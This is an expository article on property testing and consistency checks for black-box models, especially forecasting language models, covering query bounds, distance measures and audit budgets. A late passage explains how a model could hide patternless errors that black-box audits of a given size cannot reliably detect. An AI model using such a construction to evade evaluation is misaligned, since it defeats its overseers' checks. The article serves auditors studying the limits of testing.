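# Property testing and the number of queries needed to find inconsistency in black-box models

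## What it means to test a black-box function for consistency

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how few values of a function one has to look at to tell whether the function obeys some rule or is far from obeying it. The function may be a table too large to read, or the behaviour of a program or a machine-learning model. A model is a black-box function when one can study it only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. Giving it one input and reading the output is one query. Researchers in the field mostly count queries, and running time is a secondary concern.

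Consistency rules matter most when nobody knows the right answers. Ordinary evaluation compares outputs with an answer key, but many tasks have none, such as forecasting future events or choosing chess moves when the model plays better than anyone who could grade it. Even then, people often know how the right answers to different questions must fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. A team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, so the model should put Argentina's chance of getting through at 50% or more. If it answers 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, whatever the true chances are, but the pair alone does not show which.

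The general form uses two relations, P among inputs and Q among outputs. A consistency rule for a function f is the requirement that

whenever P(x₁, …, xₖ) holds, Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)) holds too.

In the football case, P is "the first event cannot happen without the second" and Q is "the first number is no larger than the second". A violation is a tuple of inputs for which P holds and Q fails. A violation proves an error only if the correct answers always satisfy the rule, so Fluri and colleagues work mainly with rules that have no exceptions. They accept missing some bugs so that every violation they find is a real error.

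Although inconsistent answers show that a model has made an error, consistent answers don't show that its forecasts are accurate. For example, a model that answers 50% to every question never breaks the football rule, but its forecasts are useless.

### Existence, frequency and distance

Given a function and a rule it should obey, one can ask three different questions. The first is whether any violation exists. The second is how common violations are, which is measured by the violation rate δ, the probability that a randomly drawn tuple is a violation. The third is how much of the function would have to change, which is measured by the distance ε, the smallest share of outputs that one must change to make the function obey the rule everywhere. A function is ε-far from the rule if its distance is at least ε. Finding violations in 2% of pairs does not imply that 2% of the answers are wrong,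 though people easily confuse these measures.

A function of three bits has only eight possible inputs, so it can be written out in full. One rule it might have to obey is monotonicity, which means that turning a 0 into a 1 in the input never lowers the output. The majority function, which outputs 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1, obeys this rule. Changing its output at 111 from 1 to 0 would break the rule.

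| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two inputs are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Each of the eight inputs has three neighbours, which gives 12 pairs when each pair is counted once. The output now falls from 1 to 0 on three of these pairs, going from 011, 101 or 110 up to 111, and does not fall on the other nine. The violation rate over neighbouring pairs is therefore 3/12, or 25%. The distance is 1/8, or 12.5%, because restoring the output at 111 alone removes every violation.

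The distance can also be larger than the violation rate. The function that outputs the opposite of the first bit breaks monotonicity on the four neighbouring pairs that differ in that bit, so its violation rate is 4/12. These pairs have no inputs in common, so any repair must change at least one output in each pair, and therefore at least four of the eight outputs. Setting every output to 1 changes exactly four, so the distance is 1/2.

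The violation rate also depends on how one draws the tuples. Monotonicity constrains every pair of inputs where the second has all the 1s of the first and at least one more, including pairs that aren't neighbours. On three bits there are 19 such pairs. The changed majority function still violates only three of them, so its violation rate over this larger set is about 16%, while its distance is still 1/8.

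Unlike the violation rate, distance is directly linked to correctness: if the true answers obey the rule, the share of wrong outputs is at least the distance. This is because replacing every wrong output with the true one makes the function obey the rule, though fewer changes might be enough. The share of wrong outputs can be much larger than the distance. If all eight outputs in the example should be 0, the changed function is wrong at three inputs, but changing one output would still make it monotone.

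### Why nobody can rule out a single violation cheaply

Of the three questions, people usually want the existence question answered, but this is hopeless for large functions. Roughgarden (2015) illustrates this in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* with a monotone function altered at one input, where a small number of queries is unlikely to find the alteration.

A function of 30 yes-or-no features has 2³⁰ possible inputs, a little over a billion. If it outputs 1 on all of them, it is monotone. Changing the output to 0 on one random input, other than the one with all features at 0, breaks monotonicity, because switching one of that input's features from 1 to 0 now raises the output. Until a checker queries the altered input, every answer is 1, just as it would be for the clean function, so the answers can't help it choose the next query. With q queries, its chance of finding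 the altered input is at most q/(2³⁰ − 1). A checker that passes the clean function with probability at least 2/3 can pass each altered one with probability at most 1/3 if it is to fail them with probability at least 2/3. That difference of at least 1/3 can only come from querying the altered input, so the checker needs about 358 million queries. To be certain, it must query every input except the one with all features at 0.

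This is a worst-case result. If violations are common, the first few random tuples may reveal one, which is enough to prove the function inconsistent, but establishing that there are no violations takes many more queries.

### Testers and the promise that makes them cheap

Property testing avoids this obstacle by weakening the requirement. A tester for a rule is a randomized procedure that takes a chosen ε, queries the function, and accepts or rejects it. The tester must accept any function that obeys the rule, and reject any function that is ε-far from the rule, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. Either verdict counts as correct for a function that breaks the rule but is closer than ε to obeying it. The function with one altered output in a billion falls into this gap, so the tester does not need the many queries it would take to detect the alteration. Theorists call the restriction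 to functions that are either consistent or ε-far a promise.

How much this helps depends on the rule. *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) gives a favourable case. Suppose a model approves or refuses a loan at each of n income levels, with everything else about the applicant held fixed, and the rule is that an approval at one income implies approval at every higher income. In order of income, the outputs of a consistent model are a run of 0s (refusals) followed by a run of 1s (approvals). For ε = 1%, the tester queries 200 evenly spaced incomes, then about 220 random ones, and rejects the model if it finds an approval at a lower income than a refusal.

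A consistent function always passes. If a function is 1%-far, the tester rejects it immediately when the 200 evenly spaced answers are out of order. Otherwise, those answers switch from 0 to 1 at most once, and the switch must fall inside one gap between neighbouring grid points, which holds at most half a percent of all incomes. Outside that gap, the grid answers determine what a consistent function would output. If fewer than half a percent of incomes had the wrong output there, correcting them and rewriting the gap would make the function consistent while changing fewer than 1% of outputs, which is impossible for a 1%-far function. So at least half a percent of incomes have outputs that contradict the grid, and the probability that 220 random queries all miss them is at most 0.995²²⁰, just under 1/3. The total is 420 queries, whether there are a million income levels or a trillion.

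Checking random pairs is much less efficient for the same rule. Suppose a model orders a million income levels from lowest to highest and refuses the first block, approves the next 10,000, refuses the 10,000 after that, and approves the rest. Its distance from the rule is exactly 1%, but only about one random pair in 5,000 is a violation. Goldreich proves that for this rule the violation rate over random pairs is always at least half the square of the distance, and the rate in this example is about four times that minimum. A tester that draws independent pairs therefore needs thousands of them, while the grid needs 420 queries in all. How small the violation rate can be at a given distance depends on the rule and has to be proved.

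The loan tester never rejects a consistent function, so it has one-sided error. A tester that may err in both directions has two-sided error. One-sided error suits consistency checking because the tester rejects only after seeing answers that no consistent function could have given, and anyone can inspect those answers. However, it can require many more queries. Goldreich considers the property that more than half of a function's n outputs are 1. A tester with two-sided error estimates the share of 1s from a random sample, whose size grows as 1/ε² and does not depend on n. A tester with one-sided error cannot reject until it has seen 0s at half of all inputs, because until then the unseen outputs might all be 1s.

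The success probability of 2/3 is a convention. Repeating a tester with fresh randomness and taking the majority result makes the error shrink exponentially in the number of repetitions. If the tester has one-sided error, a single rejection is enough to reject the function, so the probability of accepting an ε-far function after five runs is at most (1/3)⁵, about 0.4%.

An adaptive tester uses earlier answers to choose later queries, while a non-adaptive tester, such as the loan tester, fixes all its queries in advance. One can convert any adaptive tester into a non-adaptive one by listing every query it might make under every possible run of answers, but the list grows quickly. Ten adaptive queries with yes-or-no answers can become as many as 1,023 non-adaptive ones. For many rules, adaptive testers need as many queries as non-adaptive ones, but for others they need considerably fewer.

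The query complexity of a rule is the number of queries that the best tester needs on the function that is hardest to test. A working tester gives an upper bound on this number, while a lower bound requires a proof that no tester can succeed with fewer queries. Ideally, the query complexity depends only on ε, as in the loan example, but for other rules it grows with the number of possible inputs.

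When a tester accepts a function, the result shows only that the tester would probably have rejected an ε-far one. The function may still contain violations. Nor does acceptance mean that the function is close to the rule with probability 2/3, since that probability would also depend on how likely ε-far functions were to begin with. Goldreich lists four circumstances in which such an approximate result is useful: the functions met in practice are either perfect or very bad, a nearly consistent function is almost as useful as a consistent one, the tester serves as a quick first screen before a slow exact check, or an exact check is infeasible. The first is doubtful for a strong model, which is likely to be right nearly everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. The second depends on how much harm a single bad answer does.

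### Where the field came from

Property testing grew out of attempts to check computer programs. In 1989 Blum and Kannan proposed program checkers, which check a program's answer on a given input while the program is in use, by also calling it on other inputs. Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, credits them and Lipton with a two-stage plan in which a self-tester rejects programs that are wrong on many inputs, and a self-corrector then recovers the right value at any one input from a program that is mostly right. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, in work first presented in 1990, included a test of whether a function is linear, and Roughgarden calls their paper the "unofficial beginning" of the field. Rubinfeld and Sudan (1996), in *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing*, identified why such tests work. A property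 has a robust characterization if it is equivalent to many small local conditions, and every function that is ε-far from having the property breaks at least a fixed share ρ of them. Checking 2/ρ random conditions is then enough for a tester. Up to this point the functions were mostly algebraic and the purpose was to check programs or written proofs. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*, published in full in 1998, made testing a subject in its own right. They allowed any property, adaptive queries and two-sided error, and they built testers for graph properties, such as whether a graph can be coloured with k colours so that no two linked points match. They also allowed inputs to be drawn from non-uniform distributions, so that an error on a common input could count more than an error on a rare one.

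## Choosing the rule and the measure of distance

Before querying a model, an auditor has to choose the rule that its outputs should obey and a way to measure how far the model is from obeying it. Either choice can change whether the model passes. A model can pass a test for one rule and fail a test for a closely related one, and the same faulty outputs can make up a tenth of a function by one measure and a ten-millionth by another.

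### Which rules hold strictly

Forecasting is a good example, because probability theory supplies many rules. Fluri and colleagues used four. With F(A) for the probability that a model gives to an event A, they are:

- **Negation:** F(A) and F(not A) add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question get the same forecast.
- **Monotonicity over time:** if a quantity can only move one way, forecasts for later dates must move that way too. The world record for the 100 metres can only fall, so the time forecast for 2032 should be no slower than the one for 2028.
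- **Bayes' rule:** F(A) × F(B given A) equals F(B) × F(A given B), because each product is the probability that both events happen.

In 2023 GPT-4, then a leading model, broke even the negation rule, but that result is now history.

Negation and Bayes' rule follow from the axioms of probability, so they have no exceptions as long as the questions describe the intended events. Monotonicity over time is just as strict for deadlines, since anything that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2030. It is slightly weaker for sports records, which officials occasionally annul. The paraphrase rule depends on a judgement that two wordings mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong. For example, a prime minister can retire and hand over to a party colleague without the government falling, so a model may be right to give different probabilities to "Will the government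 fall this year?" and "Will the prime minister leave office this year?"

Writing questions for the strict rules also takes judgement. A forecasting question usually has detailed criteria for settling it, and its negation must settle every borderline case the opposite way. Conditional questions are easy to misread because the probability of B given that A turns out to be true can differ from the probability of B if somebody made A happen.

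*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to write tuples of related questions and another to judge them. The judge approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations, but only 369 of 404 sets of outcomes meant to cover every possibility without overlap. The researchers then read 50 approved tuples of each kind and found no mistakes, but at 95% confidence up to 5.8% of the approved tuples of a given kind could still be faulty, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. A violation rate of 5% on such questions could therefore come entirely from bad questions. An auditor can rule this out by reading the tuples that the model violated, which are usually far fewer than the tuples tested.

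When the outputs are free text, the tester also has to decide whether two answers agree. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, report that most studies decide this with automatic similarity scores, which often miss differences in meaning. Forecasts don't have this problem because the outputs are numbers.

### How large a violation is

A model that gives 50% to an event and 51% to its negation breaks the rule that the two must sum to 100%, but the violation hardly matters. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of a violation by the largest profit a trader could guarantee from it, whatever happens. The trader may move the model's forecast q for an event to any other value p. This earns log p − log q if the event happens and log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it does not, using natural logarithms.

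For the negation rule, suppose the model gives a to the event and b to its negation. The trader does best by moving the two forecasts to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p. The total profit is then 2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) if the event happens, and 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b) if it does not. Choosing p so that these are equal gives a guaranteed profit of

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

When two forecasts should total 100%, forecasts of 50% and 60% give the trader a profit of 0.01 for moving them to about 45% and 55%. Forecasts of 50% and 51% give only 0.0001. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they give 0.057 because an error near 0% or 100% is more serious than one in the middle. Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as a failure when the profit reaches 0.01.

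They applied this measure to ten rules, using questions from forecasting sites and questions that a model had written from news articles. Each forecaster received every question separately and answered 500 tuples per rule, except for one expensive model that answered 50. On the questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of negation tuples and 56% of paraphrase tuples, but only 27% of tuples for the rule that an event cannot be likelier than something it implies. Failure rates on different rules are not comparable, and the lower figure does not show that the model handled implication better, because two unrelated probabilities satisfy the implication rule half the time but rarely add up to almost exactly 1, as the negation rule requires.

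Violations of some rules also track inaccuracy more closely than violations of others. Paleka and colleagues measured inaccuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Violations of the conditional rule, F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B), had a correlation of 0.92 with inaccuracy on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. One reason may be that a forecaster can satisfy the negation rule without knowing anything. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase rules but fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. However, the study covered few forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

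A developer can also improve a model on one rule without improving it elsewhere. When Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's adjusted ones, the forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training an eight-billion-parameter model to forecast reduced its violations on these tests by 15% overall, but its consistency on negation got worse. An auditor therefore needs some rules that the developer did not use in training.

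An auditor can test everything that probability theory implies for a given set of questions at once, rather than one rule at a time. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases this test on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which says that a set of forecasts fits some probability distribution exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. Linear programming can find the combination with the largest guaranteed profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this profit, per unit staked, is also a distance, the smallest x such that moving every forecast by at most x makes the set consistent. In the paper's example, a model gives 40% and 38.33% to two outcomes that exclude each other, and 81.67% to the event that one of them happens. The first two forecasts sum to 3.34 points less than the third, and moving each forecast by a third of that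 gap, 1.11 points, makes them consistent.

This distance and ε treat small errors very differently. If a model answers 50% to every question and 51% to every negation, half of its answers must change to make it consistent, so ε is 1/2, but no forecast has to move by more than half a percentage point. For numerical outputs, an auditor should report both how many answers are inconsistent and by how much.

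### What recent models do

Models from 2025 and 2026 still often give inconsistent forecasts, though the results depend heavily on the task. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro with little reasoning gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas on a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search by asking for the probabilities of an event and its negation, which should add up to 100%. The root-mean-square error in the total was about 28 percentage points on questions from prediction markets and 13 on questions drawn from economic and other datasets. They then trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, which removed over 80% of the inconsistency by each measure and improved the Brier score by 9%. A language model asked to reconcile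 the forecasts without this training removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found that seven newer models almost always satisfied simple rules such as negation. The tasks put all the evidence in the prompt, whereas GPT-5.1 searched the web separately for each question and could find different articles, which may explain much of the difference between the results. The newer models did worse on the law of total probability. For example, the probability that a claim is true should equal the average of its probability if the source is careful and its probability if the source is careless, weighted by how likely each kind of source is. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were off by less than two percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded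 the questions.

*OptimismBench* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Claude Opus 4.6 never gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone, but on 29% of items its forecasts moved in the wrong direction as a quantity in the question increased. Passing a test of an easy rule is therefore weak evidence that a model follows a harder one.

The way an auditor asks the questions can matter as much as the rule. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events in a stock's next-day return, using a separate query for each event. The average distance from consistency ranged from about 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores differed by only about a tenth. Adding an irrelevant remark to the single-event queries could increase GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency tenfold, and asking about all 14 events in one query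 removed almost all of it. The effect of asking about events together may be why most models did very well on the consistency measures in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compare the probabilities of different outcomes of the same event. If users ask their questions in separate conversations, an auditor should do the same.

### Which inputs should count

Once the rule is fixed, distance depends on how much each input counts. The standard choice, uniform distance, counts all inputs equally. Suppose a function of 40 yes-or-no features breaks a rule only because of its output on one of its 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) inputs. Its uniform distance is about 0.00000000009%, so it counts as consistent for a tester with ε = 1%. It would still count as consistent with a billion wrong outputs, since they make up less than 0.1% of all outputs.

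An alternative is to weight inputs by how often they occur in use. The distance is then the smallest probability, over functions g that obey the rule, that f(x) and g(x) differ on an input x drawn from the deployment distribution D. One bad output in a trillion can make this distance 1% if its input accounts for 1% of requests. An auditor who knows D can design the tester around it, but often the auditor can only draw examples from D, such as recent requests, without knowing how likely each one was. A distribution-free tester must then work for every D, using the examples along with queries it selects.

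This generality can require many more queries. A conjunction is a function that outputs 1 exactly when certain features have required values. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under uniform distance, a tester can check whether a function is a conjunction with a number of queries that does not depend on the number of features n. A distribution-free tester needs a number that grows as a power of n. For monotonicity, the number can grow exponentially.

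Weighting by use can also hide a violation even when one of its inputs is common, because changing the output on an input that never occurs adds nothing to the distance. Suppose users often ask a model whether an event will happen and never ask the negated question. Any inconsistent pair of answers can be repaired without adding to the distance by changing the answer to the negated question, even if the other answer is the wrong one. An auditor who creates negations of real questions should therefore report the violation rate over those pairs, because the distance under D ignores them.

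A verdict for one deployment distribution may not hold for another, but if no input becomes more than c times as likely, the distance can increase by at most a factor of c. For example, a distance of 0.1% can become at most 1% if no request becomes more than ten times as common. If the new distribution includes requests that never occurred before, there is no such limit.

### Accepting a nearly consistent function

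A standard tester may reject a model after a single unlucky query, even if the model breaks the rule so rarely that the auditor would have been happy to use it. Tolerant testing, which Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced in 2006, uses two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. The tester must accept functions at distance at most ε₁ and reject those at distance at least ε₂, each with probability at least 2/3. Either verdict is acceptable between the two thresholds. The standard definition is the case where ε₁ = 0.

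Tolerance requires more queries, even in the easiest case, where each random query shows whether that output needs to change. A tester can tell a distance of zero from 1% by making 110 queries and rejecting if any output is wrong. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 400 queries, rejecting if three or more outputs are wrong, and telling 0.9% from 1% takes roughly 7,000. For most rules, a single output does not show whether it needs to change, so testing can take many more queries.

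The profit threshold of 0.01 in the forecasting tests excludes small violations, however many there are. Tolerant testing instead allows a few violations of any size. An audit of a forecasting model may need both kinds of tolerance.

### Relative-error testing for rare outputs

Uniform distance is especially unhelpful when the output of interest is rare. Suppose a content filter checks an input for 40 warning signs and flags about one possible input in a million, or 2²⁰ of the 2⁴⁰. The rule is monotonicity, which means that adding a warning sign to a flagged input must not unflag it. A filter that flags nothing obeys this rule, and the real filter differs from that one on only a millionth of inputs. With ε = 1%, a tester could accept the real filter without making any queries, however erratic its flags are.

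Chen, De and colleagues (2024), in *Relative-error monotonicity testing*, proposed a distance that adjusts to the rarity of the output. For functions f and g with outputs 0 and 1, it is

|f⁻¹(1) △ g⁻¹(1)| / |f⁻¹(1)|.

Here f⁻¹(1) is the set of inputs on which f outputs 1, and △ selects the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets. The relative distance is the number of inputs on which f and g differ, divided by the number on which f outputs 1. The relative distance of f from a rule is its smallest relative distance to any function g that obeys the rule. If about 105,000 of the filter's outputs must change to make it monotone, its relative distance from monotonicity is 10%, while its uniform distance is about one ten-millionth. The filter that flags nothing is monotone, but it no longer makes the original filter count as close to monotone, because the relative distance between them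 is 1.

The tester also gets a sample oracle, which supplies a uniformly random input on which f outputs 1. Without it, the tester would need about a million random queries to find one such input.

The tester for monotonicity repeatedly takes a flagged input from the oracle, adds one random warning sign, and rejects if the filter no longer flags the result. If N inputs are flagged and the relative distance is ε, there are at least εN/2 pairs in which adding one warning sign to a flagged input produces an unflagged one. With 40 features, there are at most 40 signs to add, so each attempt finds a violation with probability at least ε/80. For ε = 10%, that is 1/800, and 880 attempts are enough to find a violation with probability 2/3.

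Even with thousands of features, monotonicity limits how many neighbours the tester must consider for each flagged input. If a monotone filter flags an input that lacks k warning signs, it must also flag all 2ᵏ inputs obtained by adding any combination of them, so k can be at most log₂ N. The tester therefore takes several flagged inputs, picks the one that lacks the most signs, and queries random inputs that add some of those signs. If it lacks more than 2 log₂ N signs, there are over N² such inputs and only N flagged ones, so almost every query reveals a violation. Otherwise, there are at most about 2 log₂ N neighbours to consider, which is 40 in this example. The number of attempts stays around a thousand whether the filter has 40 features or 4,000.

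Researchers have since studied other rules. In the table, n is the number of features, N is the number of inputs with output 1, and "about" means ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors.

| Rule that f should obey | Queries under uniform distance | Queries and samples under relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | at most about √n/ε² | at most about (log N)/ε, at least about (log N)^(2/3) |
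| k-junta: depends on at most k features | at most about k/ε | at most about k/ε |
| s-term DNF formula: outputs 1 when at least one of s conjunctions holds | at most about s/ε | at most a power of s/ε |
| Halfspace: outputs 1 when a weighted sum of features passes a threshold | at most a power of 1/ε | at least about log n, at most a power of n/ε |

For juntas, running a standard tester with a smaller ε would take about 2ᵏ/ε queries, because a k-junta may output 1 on only one input in 2ᵏ. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to about k/ε, which matches the standard tester. DNF formulas are harder to test because deleting one feature from one conjunction can double the number of inputs with output 1. The DNF tester splits the formula into groups whose conjunctions share a long common part and otherwise depend on few features.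 It then tests each group separately and accepts if the total number of conjunctions is at most s.

Among these rules, only halfspaces require a number of samples and queries that grows with n under relative distance but not under uniform distance. Chen, De and colleagues (2025), in *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error*, proved this with halfspaces that output 1 only near a hidden centre. Nearly all the inputs with output 1 differ from the centre in exactly the same number of features, and the functions that are far from every halfspace differ from these halfspaces only at that distance. A small number of samples looks the same in both cases and does not reveal the centre, so the tester cannot determine where to query. The proof shows that the requirement must eventually grow, but with its constants the lower bound on samples is still below one for a million features, so it is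 no obstacle to a practical audit.

Better testers exist when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2026) gives one whose number of queries does not depend on n, provided it receives an accurate estimate of how often the output is 1. However, the bound on the number of queries contains (1/ε)¹⁴, which is 10¹⁴ for ε = 10%.

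### Using logged cases as the oracle

For a deployed model, the obvious substitute for the sample oracle is a log of past cases with the rare output, such as payments that a fraud detector blocked or messages that a filter flagged. Such logs contain the inputs that people sent, while the theorems assume that every input with output 1 is equally likely. A log may also be incomplete, for instance if it contains only cases that someone appealed. Any violation that the monotonicity tester finds from a logged case is still real, but the proof no longer guarantees that the tester will find one when the model is far from monotone.

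The auditor also needs to query the model on new inputs, because a log of flagged cases does not contain the cases that the filter missed. Suppose a filter flags a single input but none of the inputs with additional warning signs. If only the logged input counted, the distance would be zero, because a monotone filter that flags all of these inputs gives the same answer on the logged one. The relative distance is 1, because the smallest repair changes one output and the filter flags one input. Relative-error testing therefore differs from weighting the inputs by a log of flagged cases.

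The method applies to any yes-or-no output, such as whether a model refuses a request, but it helps only when the output labelled 1 is rare. Otherwise, the problem with uniform distance returns. The method also doesn't help when few of the inputs with that output violate the rule. If the filter has 2²⁰ flagged inputs and changing one output would make it monotone, its relative distance is about one in a million, and a tester with ε = 10% may accept it. Setting ε low enough to guarantee rejection would raise the number of attempts from 880 to about 92 million. Checking every flagged input against all its neighbours would take at most 42 million.

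## How many random checks it takes to find a rare violation

After choosing a rule and a way of drawing inputs, an auditor has to decide how many checks to run. The simplest plan is to draw tuples at random and stop at the first violation. Checking a tuple means querying the model on every input in it, so checking an event against its negation takes two queries.

### The budget for random search

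A random check misses with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the violation rate. If the draws are independent, m checks all miss with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. This is never more than e^(−mδ), so the failure probability is at most η once

m ≥ ln(1/η)/δ.

For δ = 0.001 and a 95% chance of detection, η is 0.05, so ln(20)/0.001, or about 2,996 checks, are enough. Finding the first violation takes 1/δ, or 1,000 checks, on average, but an auditor who stops after 1,000 checks has a 37% chance of finding none.

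| Violation rate | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 691 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 6,908 |
| 0.01% | 29,958 | 69,078 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 6.9 billion |

Extra certainty takes few additional checks, because η enters the formula through a logarithm. However, a violation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many checks.

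Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same formula and the same figure of 2,996, but writes that detection "requires" this many queries, when the proof shows only that this many are enough. Solving (1 − δ)ᵐ ≤ η exactly gives 2,995. The difference is trivial for rare violations but proportionally larger for common ones. At δ = 50%, the formula gives six checks, while five are enough.

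By the same formula, if m independent checks find no violations, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean checks, the rate could still be just under 0.1%. If users give the model ten million such tuples a day, there could be nearly 10,000 violations a day.

All of this assumes independent draws. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 checks by writing ten paraphrases of each of 300 questions. If the paraphrases of a question pass or fail together, the 3,000 checks give no more information than 300 would, and the auditor has a 74% chance of finding no violations when the violation rate is 0.1%.

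Estimating the violation rate δ takes far more checks than finding one violation. To estimate δ to within a tenth of its value with 95% confidence, an auditor needs to see about 384 violations, which takes about 384,000 checks when δ = 0.001.

### Why adaptive queries do not help in the worst case

To prove that an adaptive auditor sometimes can't find a violation sooner than random search would, one has to rule out every randomized procedure, and there are too many to examine one by one. In 1977, Andrew Yao published a way to rule them all out without doing so.

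Yao's minimax principle replaces a randomized procedure on a fixed function with a deterministic procedure on a random function. Suppose there is a probability distribution over functions such that every deterministic procedure with m queries fails with probability at least β on a function drawn from it. Then for every randomized procedure with m queries, there is some function on which it fails with probability at least β. This holds because a randomized procedure picks a deterministic one at random. Each possible pick fails with probability at least β on the drawn function, so the randomized procedure does too. That probability is an average over functions, so the failure probability must be at least β for at least one of them.

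For example, suppose a function has four inputs, exactly one of them has a wrong output, and the auditor may make one query. Picking the input uniformly at random finds the wrong output with probability 1/4, and no other strategy can guarantee more. If the wrong output is equally likely to be at each input, any fixed query finds it with probability 1/4. Any random choice of query therefore also succeeds with probability 1/4 on average across the four possible positions of the wrong output, so it does no better than 1/4 for at least one of them.

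The same method works for rare violations in a large input space. Suppose we take a function that obeys the rule and alter each output with probability δ so that it breaks the rule. Any deterministic procedure, even an adaptive one, gets the same answers as it would from the original function until it queries an altered input. Until then, it follows a list of m queries that is fixed before any output is altered. Each input on the list is altered with probability δ, so the procedure finds an altered one with probability at most mδ. By Yao's principle, no randomized procedure with m queries can guarantee a better chance.

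At δ = 0.001, a 95% chance of detection therefore takes at least 950 queries. Because the alterations are independent, the exact chance of detection with m different inputs is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ, which raises the requirement to 2,995 queries. Random search needs the same number, so choosing inputs more cleverly saves no queries here. The same argument applies to a rule about pairs, such as an event and its negation, with altered pairs in place of altered inputs.

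A model could contain such a patternless set of errors without storing a table as large as the input space. Srivastava's construction uses a polynomial with m random coefficients, computed in a finite number system, and alters the output wherever the polynomial's value falls in the lowest δ share of its range. Any m inputs then behave like independent draws. To withstand 3,000 queries, a model would have to store only 3,000 coefficients, while language models have billions of parameters.

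### Why every rule has a cost of order 1/ε

The violations in this construction have no pattern, while many rules force errors to show up in many places. Even so, the query complexity of a rule can't grow more slowly than 1/ε as the distance ε shrinks. The only exceptions are trivial rules, which either no function obeys or for which no function lies at some fixed distance α. Researchers long took this bound for granted. Fischer (2024) gave a general proof in *A basic lower bound for property testing*, deliberately avoiding Yao's principle.

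The proof constructs a new function by copying part of a bad function into a good one. Let U be a function at distance α from the rule, and let V be the nearest function that obeys it. U and V differ on a set D, which contains a fraction α of all inputs. Let A be a subset of D that contains a fraction ε of all inputs. The new function equals U on A and V everywhere else.

This hybrid is exactly ε-far from the rule. Its distance is at most ε because it differs from V only on A. Its distance is also at least ε. The hybrid differs from U only on the rest of D, a share α − ε, so any function that obeys the rule and is less than ε from the hybrid would be less than α from U. This is impossible because V, the nearest function to U that obeys the rule, is at distance α.

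A tester must accept V with probability at least 2/3 and the hybrid with probability at most 1/3, and it can tell them apart only by querying an input in A. Suppose it makes q queries when run on V. Its probabilities of querying each input in D add up to at most q. If A consists of the inputs that it is least likely to query, its chance of querying any of them is at most qε/α. This chance must be at least 1/3, so

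q ≥ α/(3ε).

Adaptive queries don't help, because the answers are the same as V's until the tester queries an input in A.

Under the loan rule, an approval at one income implies approval at every higher income. With property testing, the number of queries needed to check this rule does not depend on the size of the input space, but it still grows as errors become rarer. A model that approves the poorer half of applicants and refuses the richer half is at distance 1/2 from the rule, so α = 1/2. At ε = 1%, every tester needs at least 17 queries, and the tester with evenly spaced incomes uses 420. At ε = one in a million, the minimum rises to about 167,000 queries, and the tester with evenly spaced incomes uses 4.2 million.

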